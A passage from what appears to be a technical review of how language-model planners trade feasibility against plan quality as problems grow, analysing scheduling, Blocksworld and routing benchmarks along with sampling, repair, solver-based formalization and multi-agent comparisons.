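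Those negative scores partly reflect an uneven comparison. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let the random planner run each problem to its natural end, even in the version with binding limits. A model can therefore score below random even if it chose problems just as well, because only the model has to obey the limits. The drop between the two versions is still good evidence that models set limits they can't keep.

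Each problem's token limit should include some slack, but too much leaves other problems unattempted. Suppose a model has 12,000 tokens, and each problem needs 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. If it assigns 1,000 to each, it can attempt twelve problems but finish only about six. Assigning 1,200 allows ten attempts and about 8.4 finished problems, while 1,500 allows eight attempts and just under eight finished. A shared reserve would do better than any of these fixed limits, because tokens left over from problems that finish early could go to those that run long.

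A planner should assign no tokens to an unsolvable problem. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced every problem in a set with an unsolvable one, Gemini 2.5 Flash left about three-quarters of them out of its plan and Qwen 2.5 32B left out 40%. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, both trained to reason at length, left out fewer than 8% and assigned tokens to the rest. The researchers suspect that reasoning training makes models less willing to give up, though Gemini is an exception, and the two Qwen models also differ in other ways.

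## How feasibility and gain change with problem size

In the city-sensing experiment, all eight models did worse on the large tasks, but those tasks differed from the small ones in many ways at once. As a problem grows, it can have:

- more items to choose from
- a longer plan, with more actions to get right
- more constraints
- more interaction between constraints, so that satisfying one makes another harder to satisfy

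Adding items or constraints doesn't always make a problem harder. In the four-item example, a fifth item costing 120 would double the number of combinations to 32, but the buyer could rule that item out immediately. A rule against buying A and D together would make the problem easier. It would remove the best plan, A + C + D, and leave A + B as the best, which the buyer could find just by ranking the items by points per unit of cost.

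More items can also make good plans easier to find. Suppose the shop has 100 of each item and the budget is 10,000. Buying in the same ranked order gives 100 of A, 100 of B and 50 of C, which uses the whole budget and earns 11,650 points. This plan is optimal, so the simple method's optimality gap falls from 12.3% to zero. But if the 250 purchases all had different prices, the planner would have far more numbers to add up.

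### A model with a constant success rate

The earlier calculation for plans with ten or twenty independent checks works for any number. If there are n checks and the planner passes each one with probability q, then

feasibility rate = qⁿ

and even a small error rate becomes serious in a large plan.

| Success rate per check (q) | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
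| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Halving the error rate doubles the plan size a planner can handle at a given feasibility rate. For example, 37% of plans are feasible with 100 checks and a 1% error rate, and also with 200 checks and a 0.5% error rate.

The formula underestimates feasibility when errors occur together, because many violations may then make only one plan infeasible. It overestimates feasibility when q falls as the problem grows, which is likely if each decision depends on more of the others.

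It also fits a budget poorly, because a budget limits only the total. A plan with enough slack stays within budget despite a small error in one price, and errors in different prices can cancel out. If the errors are independent, the safety margin needed becomes a smaller share of the budget as the plan and the budget grow together.

### Plans with 5 to 100 actions

*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing the formula. The researchers gave four models 600 tasks with 5 to 100 actions each. Each action takes a certain time, some must finish before others can start, and the rest can run in parallel. An answer counts as correct only if the schedule is valid and finishes as early as possible, so the accuracy figures below combine feasibility and optimality.

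The prediction in the table counts each dependency between two actions as one check, with q chosen so that the prediction matches the average accuracy at five actions.

| Actions | Average dependencies | qⁿ prediction | Average of four models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 15 | 14.8 | 85% | 77% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 19.8 | 80% | 70% | 68% | 100% |
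| 30 | 35.9 | 67% | 40% | 6% | 90% |
| 50 | 78.5 | 42% | 19% | 0% | 68% |
| 100 | 271.1 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 20% |

The match at 100 actions is a coincidence, because the 5% average comes from 20% for Qwen3.6 and zero for the other three models. Each model stayed accurate up to some size, then declined faster than it would with a constant q. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 94% at 15 actions to 6% at 30, whereas a constant q based on its results at 15 would give about 86% at 30. The average curve is smooth because the models fail at different sizes, so it does not describe any single model.

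The errors also tended to occur together. Across all sizes, about 61% of the directly written plans had the right number of actions, and almost the same share had the right durations and dependencies. Zhang and colleagues infer that a complete, readable answer usually got all three right, while any other answer failed on all three. Only 39% of the plans were fully correct, so about another fifth had the right structure but the wrong finishing time.

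In a second set of tasks, about robots in a kitchen, success depended heavily on the kind of constraint. When the main difficulty was getting actions to finish at matching times, the models solved 53.8% of tasks, which averaged eight items each. They solved only 3.8% of the tasks that involved deadlines, limited stock and a choice of what to make, although these averaged seven items each.

### When the model only describes the problem

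A model that writes a formal description for a solver doesn't have to find the plan itself, so its work grows differently with problem size. When the same four models described the schedule for CP-SAT, a conventional scheduling solver, they averaged 93% on the tasks with 5 actions and 83% on those with 100. At 100 actions, three of them still scored 94% or above, but GPT-5-mini fell to 41%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the formal language. With PDDL2.1, a language designed for planning problems, average accuracy was 13% at five actions and zero from 80 actions onwards. CP-SAT needs one statement for each dependency, whereas PDDL2.1 needs several that agree with one another, including one that marks an action as finished and another that makes the next action wait for it. The same task therefore has a larger n in the formula when it is written in PDDL2.1.

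*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Each of the three models tested solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems when it wrote the moves itself. When Gemini 3 Flash instead described the problem for a solver, its accuracy stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. However, solvers often ran out of time on the large problems, so the researchers counted an exact translation as a success even if no solver had produced a plan.

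The number of possible block arrangements grows exponentially, but the number of facts needed to describe one grows much more slowly. A model that writes the description still has to get every fact right. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy dropped from above 70% at 80 blocks to 30% at 100, but returned to 100% at 100 blocks when the researchers gave it one sentence at a time.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote problems whose text stays short as the problem grows. For example, one sentence states that all the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 are in one stack. A model describing this problem directly would have to write thousands of facts. If it instead writes a short program that generates them, the length of its answer barely depends on the number of blocks.

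### Scheduling problems from easy to hard

*SCHEDBench* (August 2026) covers more kinds of problem. Sharma and Sharma tested 13 models without tools on 1,132 scheduling tasks. In the single-mode projects, each activity has a fixed duration and uses shared resources, such as workers, while it runs. In the multi-mode projects, the planner also chooses how to carry out each activity, and some resources are used up, as money is. In the job-shop problems, each job goes through a series of machines that each handle one job at a time.

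The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had these feasibility rates:

| Problem | What separates the levels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode projects | 30, 60, then 90 or 120 activities | 57% | 23% | 4% |
| Multi-mode projects | 10, 20, then 30 activities | 82% | 57% | 31% |
| Job shops | Difficulty for conventional solvers | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurse rosters from a competition | Short, medium and long tracks | 97% | 67% | 0% |

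The rates for projects fall faster than qⁿ predicts when each activity counts as one check. Starting from the easy single-mode tasks, the formula gives 32% for the medium ones and about 15% for the hard ones. If each pair of activities counts as a check, it gives 11% and less than 1%. The actual rates lie between these two predictions for both single-mode and multi-mode projects. That makes sense, because activities that compete for the same workers can't be scheduled one by one.

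Projects with 30 activities appear in both groups, so they allow a fairer comparison of the two kinds of constraint. GPT-5.5's feasibility rate fell from 57% with one mode to 31% with several modes and consumable resources, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's fell from 46% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0% to 21%, so the problem that looks harder isn't harder for every model.

The nurse rosters provide little evidence of how problem size affects the models. Nine of the 13 models, including some much weaker than GPT-5.5, had the same result, 67%, on the medium track, so the result probably depends mostly on the particular tasks.

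### Safe schedules and enormous gaps

A planner can always find a feasible schedule for a single-mode project or a job shop by running everything one step at a time in a permitted order. This is slow, but these problems have no deadlines. GPT-5.5 still failed on 96% of the hard single-mode projects, either by putting activities in the wrong order or by running too many at once, perhaps to shorten the schedule.

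GPT-5.5 may have done the opposite on job shops. Its 395 feasible schedules on 470 plainly worded tasks had a median gap of 4.3% but a mean gap of 747.1%, because some were extremely poor. The gaps aren't published by problem type, but other models' averages give some indirect evidence about which type the poor schedules came from.

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced feasible schedules only for the competition nurse rosters, with a mean gap of 1,550%. Even if GPT-5.5's 45 feasible rosters from the same competition had the same mean gap, they would account for less than a quarter of its total gap. Its 98 feasible job-shop schedules are the most likely source of the rest, because running a large job shop one step at a time can take more than ten times as long as the best schedule. Qwen3.5-27B's results fit this explanation. When the wording of the same tasks changed, its median gap rose from 12.5% to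 215.7%, and the share of its feasible schedules that were job shops or competition rosters rose from 47% to 59%.

If this is right, GPT-5.5 reached 96–100% feasibility on job shops with schedules too poor to be worth using, so that rate is weak evidence that the model can handle large problems.

### The same problem in different words

Sharma and Sharma also rewrote the tasks without changing the underlying problems. They shuffled the constraints, changed the theme (from manufacturing to film production, for instance) and paraphrased the sentences. They then compared the number of violations per scheduled item before and after each change.

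Only shuffling had an effect clearly larger than random variation for several models. The typical task changed by 0.116 violations per item for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.041 for GPT-5.4. Some tasks improved and others got worse, so most of the effect cancels out in the average over all tasks. For GPT-5.5, at least three-quarters of the tasks showed no change.

All three changes together had a much larger effect on GPT-5.5. On the same 100 single-mode projects, its feasibility rate fell from 82% with plain wording to 20%, a drop of 62 percentage points. That is more than the 53 points it lost between the easy and hard projects, all of which had the varied wording. A curve of feasibility against size therefore applies only to the wording used to produce it. Job shops were again an exception, with a feasibility rate of 98% under both wordings.

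### Adding one constraint at a time

In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) increased the number of constraints from 1 to 200, one at a time. They arranged tasks in layers, and each constraint required one task to finish before another could start. They left out any constraint that the existing ones already implied.

A second version added periods when resources were unavailable, earliest start times, deadlines and pairs of tasks that couldn't overlap. A third put similar rules into a story about moving server racks between two data centres. Each level had ten problems, and a solver confirmed that every problem had a feasible schedule.

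The table gives the first level at which each model solved fewer than seven of the ten problems. The weighted scores average feasibility over all 200 levels, with more weight on higher levels and a maximum score of 1.

| Model | Order rules only, five layers | All rules, synthetic | All rules, data centre | Weighted score, synthetic | Weighted score, data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | never | never | 95 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
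| o3 | never | never | 49 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | never | 40 | 61 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 | 22 | 6 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

The exact levels are unreliable because each has only ten problems. A model with a constant feasibility rate of 90% would have about a 92% chance of solving fewer than seven problems at one or more of the 200 levels. The weighted scores are better for comparing models because they use all the results.

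Jain and Wetter conclude that interaction between constraints is the main obstacle, because strong models handled the order rules almost perfectly but did far worse when the other rules were added. This pattern holds for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for GPT-5 or o3 on the synthetic problems. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of having more constraints. One sample problem with 12 tasks lists 49 pairs of tasks that can't overlap, in addition to its order rules and time limits.

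Deadlines may matter more than either. When a problem has only rules about task order, running the tasks one at a time in a permitted order always works, and finding such an order takes little computation. A deadline, which is a hard budget on time, can make that slow schedule infeasible.

The rankings changed considerably in the data-centre version. o3 had the best weighted score on the synthetic problems but came fourth in the data centre, while Grok 4 rose from fifth to second. Jain and Wetter attribute the change to the way constraints combine in a realistic setting, for instance when several jobs with deadlines need the same forklift. The synthetic sample prompt calls only for a feasible schedule, but the data-centre sample also includes an instruction to minimise total downtime, so some models may have broken rules in trying to shorten the schedule.

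### Hard for a solver, hard for a model

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, used logic formulas to test whether the time a conventional solver takes predicts which problems a language model will fail to solve. The models had to decide whether any choice of true and false values would satisfy every condition in a formula. Verma compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same number of conditions per variable. At about 60 variables, one family took a solver 51 times as much work as the other, measured by the number of dead ends the solver reached.

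The models were not consistently more accurate on the family that was easier for the solver. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on that family and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. Averaged over the three models, the difference was only 1.7 points.

This is weaker evidence than the 51-fold difference suggests, because Verma tested the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and at up to 24 variables the solver's work differed less than fourfold. The models also answered only yes or no, so they could have guessed. But the job-shop problems in *SCHEDBench* are consistent with the result. Their difficulty levels reflect how hard they are for solvers, and GPT-5.5's feasibility rate didn't fall from easy to hard.

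Variable names and the order of the conditions had a much larger effect on one model. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five formulas in a group in their usual form, but its accuracy on the same formulas fell to 6.7% after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the conditions.

### Plan quality as block problems grow

To see what happens to quality, it helps to have problems with known optimal plans at every size. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built such problems in Blocksworld and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro. The model must collect certain blocks from different towers and stack them in a given order. In the standard version, each tower contains at most one of these blocks, and the lowest block of the new stack stays where it is. The minimum number of steps is

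2 × (number of blocks covering the wanted ones) + 2 × (number of wanted blocks − 1)

because moving any block takes two steps, one to lift it and one to put it down. If ten blocks cover two wanted ones, the best plan has 20 + 2 = 22 steps. A real test problem with this solution contained 50 blocks, most of which the model could ignore. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which helps explain how Gemini 3 Pro could solve this problem while the models in the other Blocksworld study struggled with 30 blocks.

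In one series of 33 problems, the number of towers, their height and the number of wanted blocks increased together. Gemini 3 Pro solved the first 15 problems, whose best plans ranged from 22 to 422 steps, but only one of the remaining 18. All 16 valid plans were optimal.

A constant error rate per step doesn't explain this sudden change. The first 15 plans contain 2,252 steps and no mistakes, which would be unlikely if the model made errors more often than about once in 750 steps. Even at that rate, it should have solved about six of the last 18 problems. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model reaches a limit on how much it can reason, since it used about 47 tokens for each step of the optimal plan.

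They describe the change as one from perfect plans to complete failure, but five of the 17 failed plans in this series had exactly the optimal number of steps. The model may have had the right method in those cases and made a mistake in carrying it out, since a single wrong step is enough to make a plan infeasible.

Plan quality was lower when the model had to collect one block from every tower. It produced 14 valid plans for 43 problems, and nine were optimal. The other five had between 0.3% and 70% more steps than necessary.

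Plan quality fell most when each tower contained two wanted blocks and the model had to return to it later. Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 of 50 problems, but only five of its plans were optimal. Its plans were optimal for two, four and six towers, but 31% longer than optimal for eight. Beyond that, they were usually 25% to 35% longer than optimal, and the excess didn't keep growing with the number of towers. The model had probably switched to a method that works but wastes moves.

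A hard limit on steps would make the longer, lower-quality plans infeasible. If the limit equaled the length of the optimal plan, only five of the 50 plans would be feasible. If it were 35% higher, 17 would be. These figures assume that the model would write the same plans if it knew the limit, but the sample prompt asks only for a correct plan.

### Which fails first?

In the block problems that grew in every dimension at once, plans stayed optimal until they became invalid, so feasibility failed first. When each tower had two wanted blocks, quality failed first. Gemini 3 Pro still produced valid plans for 20 towers, but none of its valid plans for eight to 20 towers was optimal. Quality probably also failed first on the job-shop problems in *SCHEDBench*.

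How feasibility and gain change with problem size depends largely on whether a simple feasible plan exists at every size. If one does, a planner can fall back on it when the problem gets too complicated, which keeps the feasibility rate high but lowers quality. However, a planner may not do so, as GPT-5.5's results on single-mode projects show. If no simple feasible plan exists, mistakes in a larger problem are more likely to leave the user without a feasible plan.

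Choosing items under a budget belongs to the first type, since buying only a few cheap items is always allowed. A trip with a fixed destination and a required number of nights belongs to the second type when the budget is barely enough, because a cautious planner can't avoid failure just by doing less.

### How far newer models have moved the curves

Newer models can handle much larger problems. In *R-ConstraintBench*, GPT-4o first fell below 70% with 18 order rules, whereas GPT-5 and o3 never did in 200 levels. In *SCHEDBench*, overall feasibility rose from 3.7% for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 to 55.9% for the April version of GPT-5.5. On job shops, it rose from zero to 98%. Both models ran at their default settings, so part of the increase may be due to different amounts of reasoning.

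All the models in these studies have since been superseded, and current ones probably fail at larger sizes. The qⁿ formula roughly estimates the improvement needed. GPT-5.5's 57% on single-mode projects with 30 activities corresponds to an error rate of 1.9% per activity. A newer model would have to reduce this to 0.35% to reach 90% on those projects, and to about 0.09% to reach 90% with 120 activities. The necessary improvement is probably larger still, because GPT-5.5's results fell faster with project size than the formula predicts.

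## What checking, repair and solvers do to the trade-off

Larger problems give a planner more chances to make a mistake, but other software can sometimes catch the mistake before the plan is used. A verifier can reject a bad plan, a repair program can fix it, and a solver can take over the search. These remedies also provide a way to test whether feasibility requires lower quality. If a remedy makes more plans feasible without making the feasible ones worse, the trade-off came from the planner's errors and not from the problem.

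### Sampling several plans and checking them

The simplest remedy is to ask a model for N plans, discard the infeasible ones and keep the best of the rest. Suppose that each plan is feasible with probability p, independently of the others. One plan fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one is feasible is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is 83% for five plans and 97% for ten if p is 0.3. A 95% chance requires 9 plans when p is 0.3, 59 when it is 0.05 and 299 when it is 0.01.

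Sampling also improves quality, because the verifier can choose among several feasible plans. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* proves that if the gaps of N feasible plans are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the best plan's average gap is 1/N of the average for one plan. The best of eight feasible plans with an average gap of 8% would then have an average gap of 1%. When drafts don't count against the budget, sampling more of them only takes extra computation. In the INTENT test, the agent paid for each tool call, so every failed attempt used up part of the budget.

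Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write solutions directly, then compared a single answer with the best feasible answer out of eight.

| Problem | One answer: feasible, gap | Best of eight: feasible, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip through a set of cities | 91%, 2.32% | 100%, 1.07% |
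| Orienteering: collect the most valuable prizes within a distance budget | 92%, 4.25% | 100%, 1.85% |
| Delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity | 80%, 8.27% | 100%, 4.53% |
| Independent set: choose as many points in a network as possible, with no two linked | 83%, 1.34% | 94%, 1.04% |

Feasibility and quality both improved on all four problems, so sampling didn't trade quality for feasibility. But the gaps fell by much less than a factor of eight, and the independent-set result doesn't fit the feasibility formula. With p = 0.83, eight independent attempts should almost never all fail, yet 6% of the instances had no feasible answer.

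The formula fails here because p differs between problems. Suppose a model's plans are feasible 60% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its overall rate is 30%, so the formula predicts a 97% chance of at least one feasible plan in ten attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because more attempts don't help on the tasks where the model always fails. Whenever p varies between tasks, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the chance of success. Extreme cases include a model that misreads the same rule every time and one whose settings make it return the same plan on every attempt.

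The hardest independent-set problems were probably the large ones. On networks of 70 to 100 points, Jiang and colleagues report an average gap of 2.29%, but only 65% of the problems had an answer within 10% of the optimum. If the average covers only feasible answers, at least 15% of the problems had no feasible answer after eight attempts. If fewer problems had lacked one, the answers more than 10% from the optimum would have raised the average above 2.29%.

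### Repairing an infeasible plan

A repair program changes a bad plan until it satisfies the constraints. FALCON, the system that *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* introduced in February 2026, combines repair with a restricted output format and sampling:

1. As the model writes, software blocks every token that would break the required format. A route must be a bracketed list, for example, and can contain only the numbers of locations that exist. This prevents unreadable answers and invented items, but it can't keep a total within a limit.
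2. A repair program written for that type of problem fixes the remaining violations. In orienteering, it removes repeated stops, then keeps dropping the stop with the lowest prize for the distance it adds until the route fits the budget. It leaves feasible plans unchanged.
3. The system draws between 8 and 64 answers and stops early if they agree. Its measure of confidence is (1 + m)/(2 + n), where n is the number of answers so far and m is the number that match the best one. It stops above 0.85, so eight identical answers are enough (0.9), but seven out of eight are not (0.8).

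With repair, every answer was feasible on all seven types of problem in the test. On independent sets, where eight samples had left 6% of the problems unsolved, FALCON reached 100% with one answer per problem and a gap of 1.18%.

The researchers also ran FALCON without repair to measure how repair affects solution quality. On round trips, repair raised feasibility from 94% to 100% and the average gap to the reference solution from 0.89% to 0.92%. On delivery routes, feasibility rose from 85% to 100% and the gap from 3.41% to 3.52%. The averages with repair include problems that had no feasible answer without it. If the gaps on the other problems stayed the same, the repaired plans were on average only about 1.4% from the reference solution on round trips and 4.1% on delivery routes.

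But the comparison may exaggerate how much feasibility repair adds. FALCON draws at least eight answers, and eight were enough for Jiang and colleagues to reach 100% on delivery routes without repair. The 85% is probably the share of individual answers that were feasible, rather than the share of problems with at least one feasible answer.

Early stopping reduces quality only slightly. Averaged over the seven problem types, FALCON used 26.7 answers with early stopping and had a gap of 2.23%, compared with 2.18% when it always drew 64. The claim that it uses 40% fewer answers than a fixed eight can't be right, because FALCON always draws at least eight.

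Repair can lose much more value when a plan has a few large items. In the four-item example, a program that removes the item with the least value per unit of cost would turn A + B + D into A + B, removing D, which costs 20, to correct an overrun of 5. The repaired plan is feasible and worth 100 points, but replacing B with C would have given the best plan, worth 114. The FALCON paper proves that the loss from repair is at most proportional to the size of the violation, but with large indivisible items the constant in that bound has to be large, so the bound guarantees little for small overruns.

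Whether repair can guarantee a feasible plan also depends on the type of problem. A repair program can always remove stops from an orienteering route, down to the starting point if necessary, and it can always split an overloaded delivery route in two because the test doesn't limit the number of vehicles. But if a traveller needs a hotel every night, it can't drop one to save money. If finding any feasible plan is hard, writing a program that always repairs a bad one is just as hard.

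### Revising travel plans after feedback

A model can also do the repair itself. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on *TravelPlanner* with GPT-4o. As in AgentSense's revision loop, the model writes a draft, a program scores it, and the model revises the weakest parts, for example by replacing an expensive hotel with a cheaper one. The loop ends when the scores are high enough, when a round adds fewer than five points, or after five rounds or 300 seconds.

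They first had the model revise only for the budget, then for all the constraints.

| Measure | Before revision | Budget only | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that pass every check | 25% or 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Plans that meet all the traveller's requirements | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Plans that pass all the commonsense checks | 35% | 35% | 55% |
| Commonsense checks passed | 88.9% | 81.1% | 91.9% |

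Fixing budget violations lowered the share of commonsense checks passed by almost eight percentage points, although the share of plans that passed all of them stayed at 35%. With eight checks per plan, this means that the plans failing at least one check went from about 1.4 failed checks each to about 2.3. A cheaper choice can fail another check if, for example, the hotel requires a longer minimum stay or the restaurant already appears elsewhere in the plan.

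After the budget revision, 35% of plans passed the commonsense checks and the same 35% passed everything. Those plans already met the traveller's requirements, so further work on the budget couldn't have raised the final pass rate. Revising for all the constraints at once avoided this problem and improved every measure.

Nimasha and colleagues don't state how many requests they used. The commonsense rates fit 100 requests with eight checks each, since 88.875% is exactly 711 out of 800. But every rate for whole plans is a multiple of 5%, which is more likely with 20 requests. The budget revision added ten successful plans if there were 100 requests, but only two if there were 20. Their two tables also give different final pass rates before revision, 25% and 20%, although the other starting figures match. The gain from revising for everything could therefore be 20 or 25 percentage points.

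These results show that satisfying one constraint can break another, but not whether meeting the constraints lowers quality, because *TravelPlanner* has no objective to maximise. The closest measure of quality comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which GPT-4o rated how well each trip suited the traveller. The full system scored 87% on this rating and passed every check on 52% of requests. Without the program that scores drafts, the figures fell to 79% and 30%. Checking the drafts therefore seems to have improved both the ratings and the pass rate, though GPT-4o was rating its own plans.

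### Training for feasibility and quality together

Training can change the plans a model writes, whereas sampling, repair and revision correct them afterwards. Jiang and colleagues trained a model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate solvers' answers from 500,000 solved examples of each type of problem. It learned to write good plans, but only 54% were feasible in orienteering and 59% in delivery routing. Most of the infeasible plans they examined exceeded a limit only slightly.

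One would expect this from imitating the best plans, because they often use nearly the whole budget and a copy with a small error has a good chance of going over. Jiang and colleagues call the behaviour "over-greedy", but the model had received no explicit information about which plans break the rules, so it may not have been trading feasibility for value.

In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a readable answer is

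ω₀ + ω₁c₁(x) + … + ωₘcₘ(x) + α / (1 + gap)

where cᵢ(x) is 1 if the plan satisfies constraint i and 0 if it doesn't. The weights ωᵢ and α set the importance of each constraint and of quality, ω₀ rewards the correct format, and an unreadable answer earns nothing. If a constraint has the same weight as quality, cutting the gap from 4% to 2% adds as much reward as lowering the chance of breaking that constraint by 1.9 percentage points. Near the optimum, the model therefore gains much more by avoiding violations than by improving its plans a little further.

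As written, the formula also gives credit for the objective of an infeasible plan. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues say that infeasible plans receive no such credit, which suits a hard budget better.

The second stage raised feasibility in orienteering from 54% to 92%, but the average gap rose from 2.32% to 4.25%. In delivery routing, feasibility rose from 59% to 80% and the gap from 6.02% to 8.27%. Jiang and colleagues argue that the larger gaps are mainly a selection effect, because the model now solves additional, harder problems, rather than a sign that it trades quality for feasibility.

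Selection can't explain all of the rise in the orienteering gap, at least if the published spreads are standard deviations. If the 54 problems per 100 that were solved before kept their gaps, the 38 newly solved ones would need an average gap of 7.0%. Even if those 38 gaps were identical, the standard deviation over all 92 would be above 3.0 percentage points, but the published figure is 2.9. Some of the already feasible plans therefore probably got worse. The trained model also left more distance and vehicle capacity unused than before, much as a planner would if it aimed for a lower limit.

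The trade-off didn't appear on independent sets, where the second stage raised feasibility from 80% to 83% and lowered the gap from 1.71% to 1.34%. In orienteering, sampling more than made up for the loss. Taking the best of eight answers from the fully trained model gave 100% feasibility and a gap of 1.85%, better on both measures than a single answer from the model trained only to imitate. Sampling would have achieved some of that gain without the second stage, since eight independent attempts, each with a 54% chance of being feasible, would almost always include a feasible one. In a comparison on large problems, the fully trained model reached similar scores with fewer samples.

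Because a repair program fixes any remaining violations, FALCON's training can focus on quality. It compares only feasible answers with one another and gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. Without this training, FALCON's plans were still always feasible, but the gap on delivery routes was 5.89% instead of 3.52%.

### Writing the problem for a solver

When a solver does the search, the model still has to describe the problem correctly. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (August 2026) tested whether models can do this on 300 scheduling problems. It used SDDL, the scheduling language mentioned earlier, which has only seven kinds of statement.

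To schedule two jobs, the model writes one statement with the machine and duration for each job and another that puts the first job before the second. A conventional program then translates these statements into constraints for a solver, such as

start of job 2 ≥ end of job 1

and the solver searches for the shortest schedule. SDDL can also express a hard budget. The model declares a resource with a fixed total and lists how much each job consumes, and the translation program adds the rule that total consumption can't exceed the total. The model never has to add up the costs. Finally, a separate verifier checks the schedule against the original problem.

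The table compares this method with having the model write the schedule itself or write ordinary code for the same solver. Each entry gives the feasibility rate and the median gap of the feasible schedules.

| Model | Schedule written directly | Ordinary solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7%, 395.8% | 21.7%, 2.6% | 55.3%, 0.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3%, 111.2% | 7.0%, 0.0% | 28.3%, 0.0% |
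| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7%, 18.3% | 56.7%, 0.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0%, 36.7% | 53.3%, 0.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0%, 24.5% | 12.0%, 0.0% | not tested |

With SDDL, Qwen solved 66 of the 71 problems it had solved directly, plus 100 others, so a selection effect is unlikely to explain its better schedules.

Access to a solver alone did not ensure feasible schedules. When Qwen wrote ordinary solver code, 62.7% of its attempts failed before producing a schedule to check, compared with 16.0% when it used SDDL. Gemini's feasibility rate fell by ten percentage points when it wrote solver code. GPT-5.5's fell by 3.7 points, or 11 problems, but its median gap dropped from 36.7% to zero. A user who has another plan to use after a failure would probably prefer GPT-5.5's solver code to the schedules it writes directly.

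Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had less success with formal descriptions in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 in a later revision, on trip planning, two kinds of meeting scheduling and logic puzzles. They report that models did worse when writing a program than when answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type, though the separate counts in the paper add up to 16. The programs' accuracy also fell sharply as the number of constraints grew.

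The two studies are compatible, because a solver helps most when a plan is hard to find and the problem is easy to describe to the solver. Amonkar and colleagues asked only for a plan that satisfies the constraints, and strong models could often find one directly, so a solver could add less. They also had the models write general Python or code for a logic solver, rather than use a small language designed for the task.

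### One agent or several at the same cost

Some researchers report better plans when several agents divide the work, but a team usually makes more calls to the model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (September 2026) tried to separate the benefit of the team from that of the extra calls. The team they tested had one agent that set subgoals, one that acted and one that criticised. All three used Qwen2.5-7B, as did the single agent they were compared with.

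The researchers used a program to improve each system's prompts, allowing roughly the same number of model calls for each, then tested the systems on new tasks. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. In 80 online shopping sessions, the team averaged 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245. Neither difference was statistically significant.

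The budgets were equal only while the program was improving the prompts. During the final test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per household task and 1.5 times as many per shopping session. This strengthens the result, because the team showed no clear advantage even with more calls. The agent that set subgoals changed the next action in only 14% of its calls, and the critic did so in 41%.

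But Dylan and colleagues didn't measure whether plans stayed within a budget, and their critic had no program for exact checks. They also tested only one small model, which newer ones have long since surpassed. Their study is therefore weak evidence against a team like AgentSense's, whose evaluator could calculate exact costs.

Repeated sampling is a hard baseline for any team to beat. Suppose one model produces a feasible plan half the time, and a verifier lets it try again after each failure, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds 87.5% of the time and needs 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts on average. A team that uses 1.8 times as much compute as one attempt would have to succeed more than 87.5% of the time to be worth using for feasibility alone.

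### When the verifier or the formal problem is wrong

Checking, repair and solvers all depend on a correct statement of the rules. Benchmarks have one because researchers build the verifier from the same data as the task, but a user who makes a request in ordinary language may not have one.

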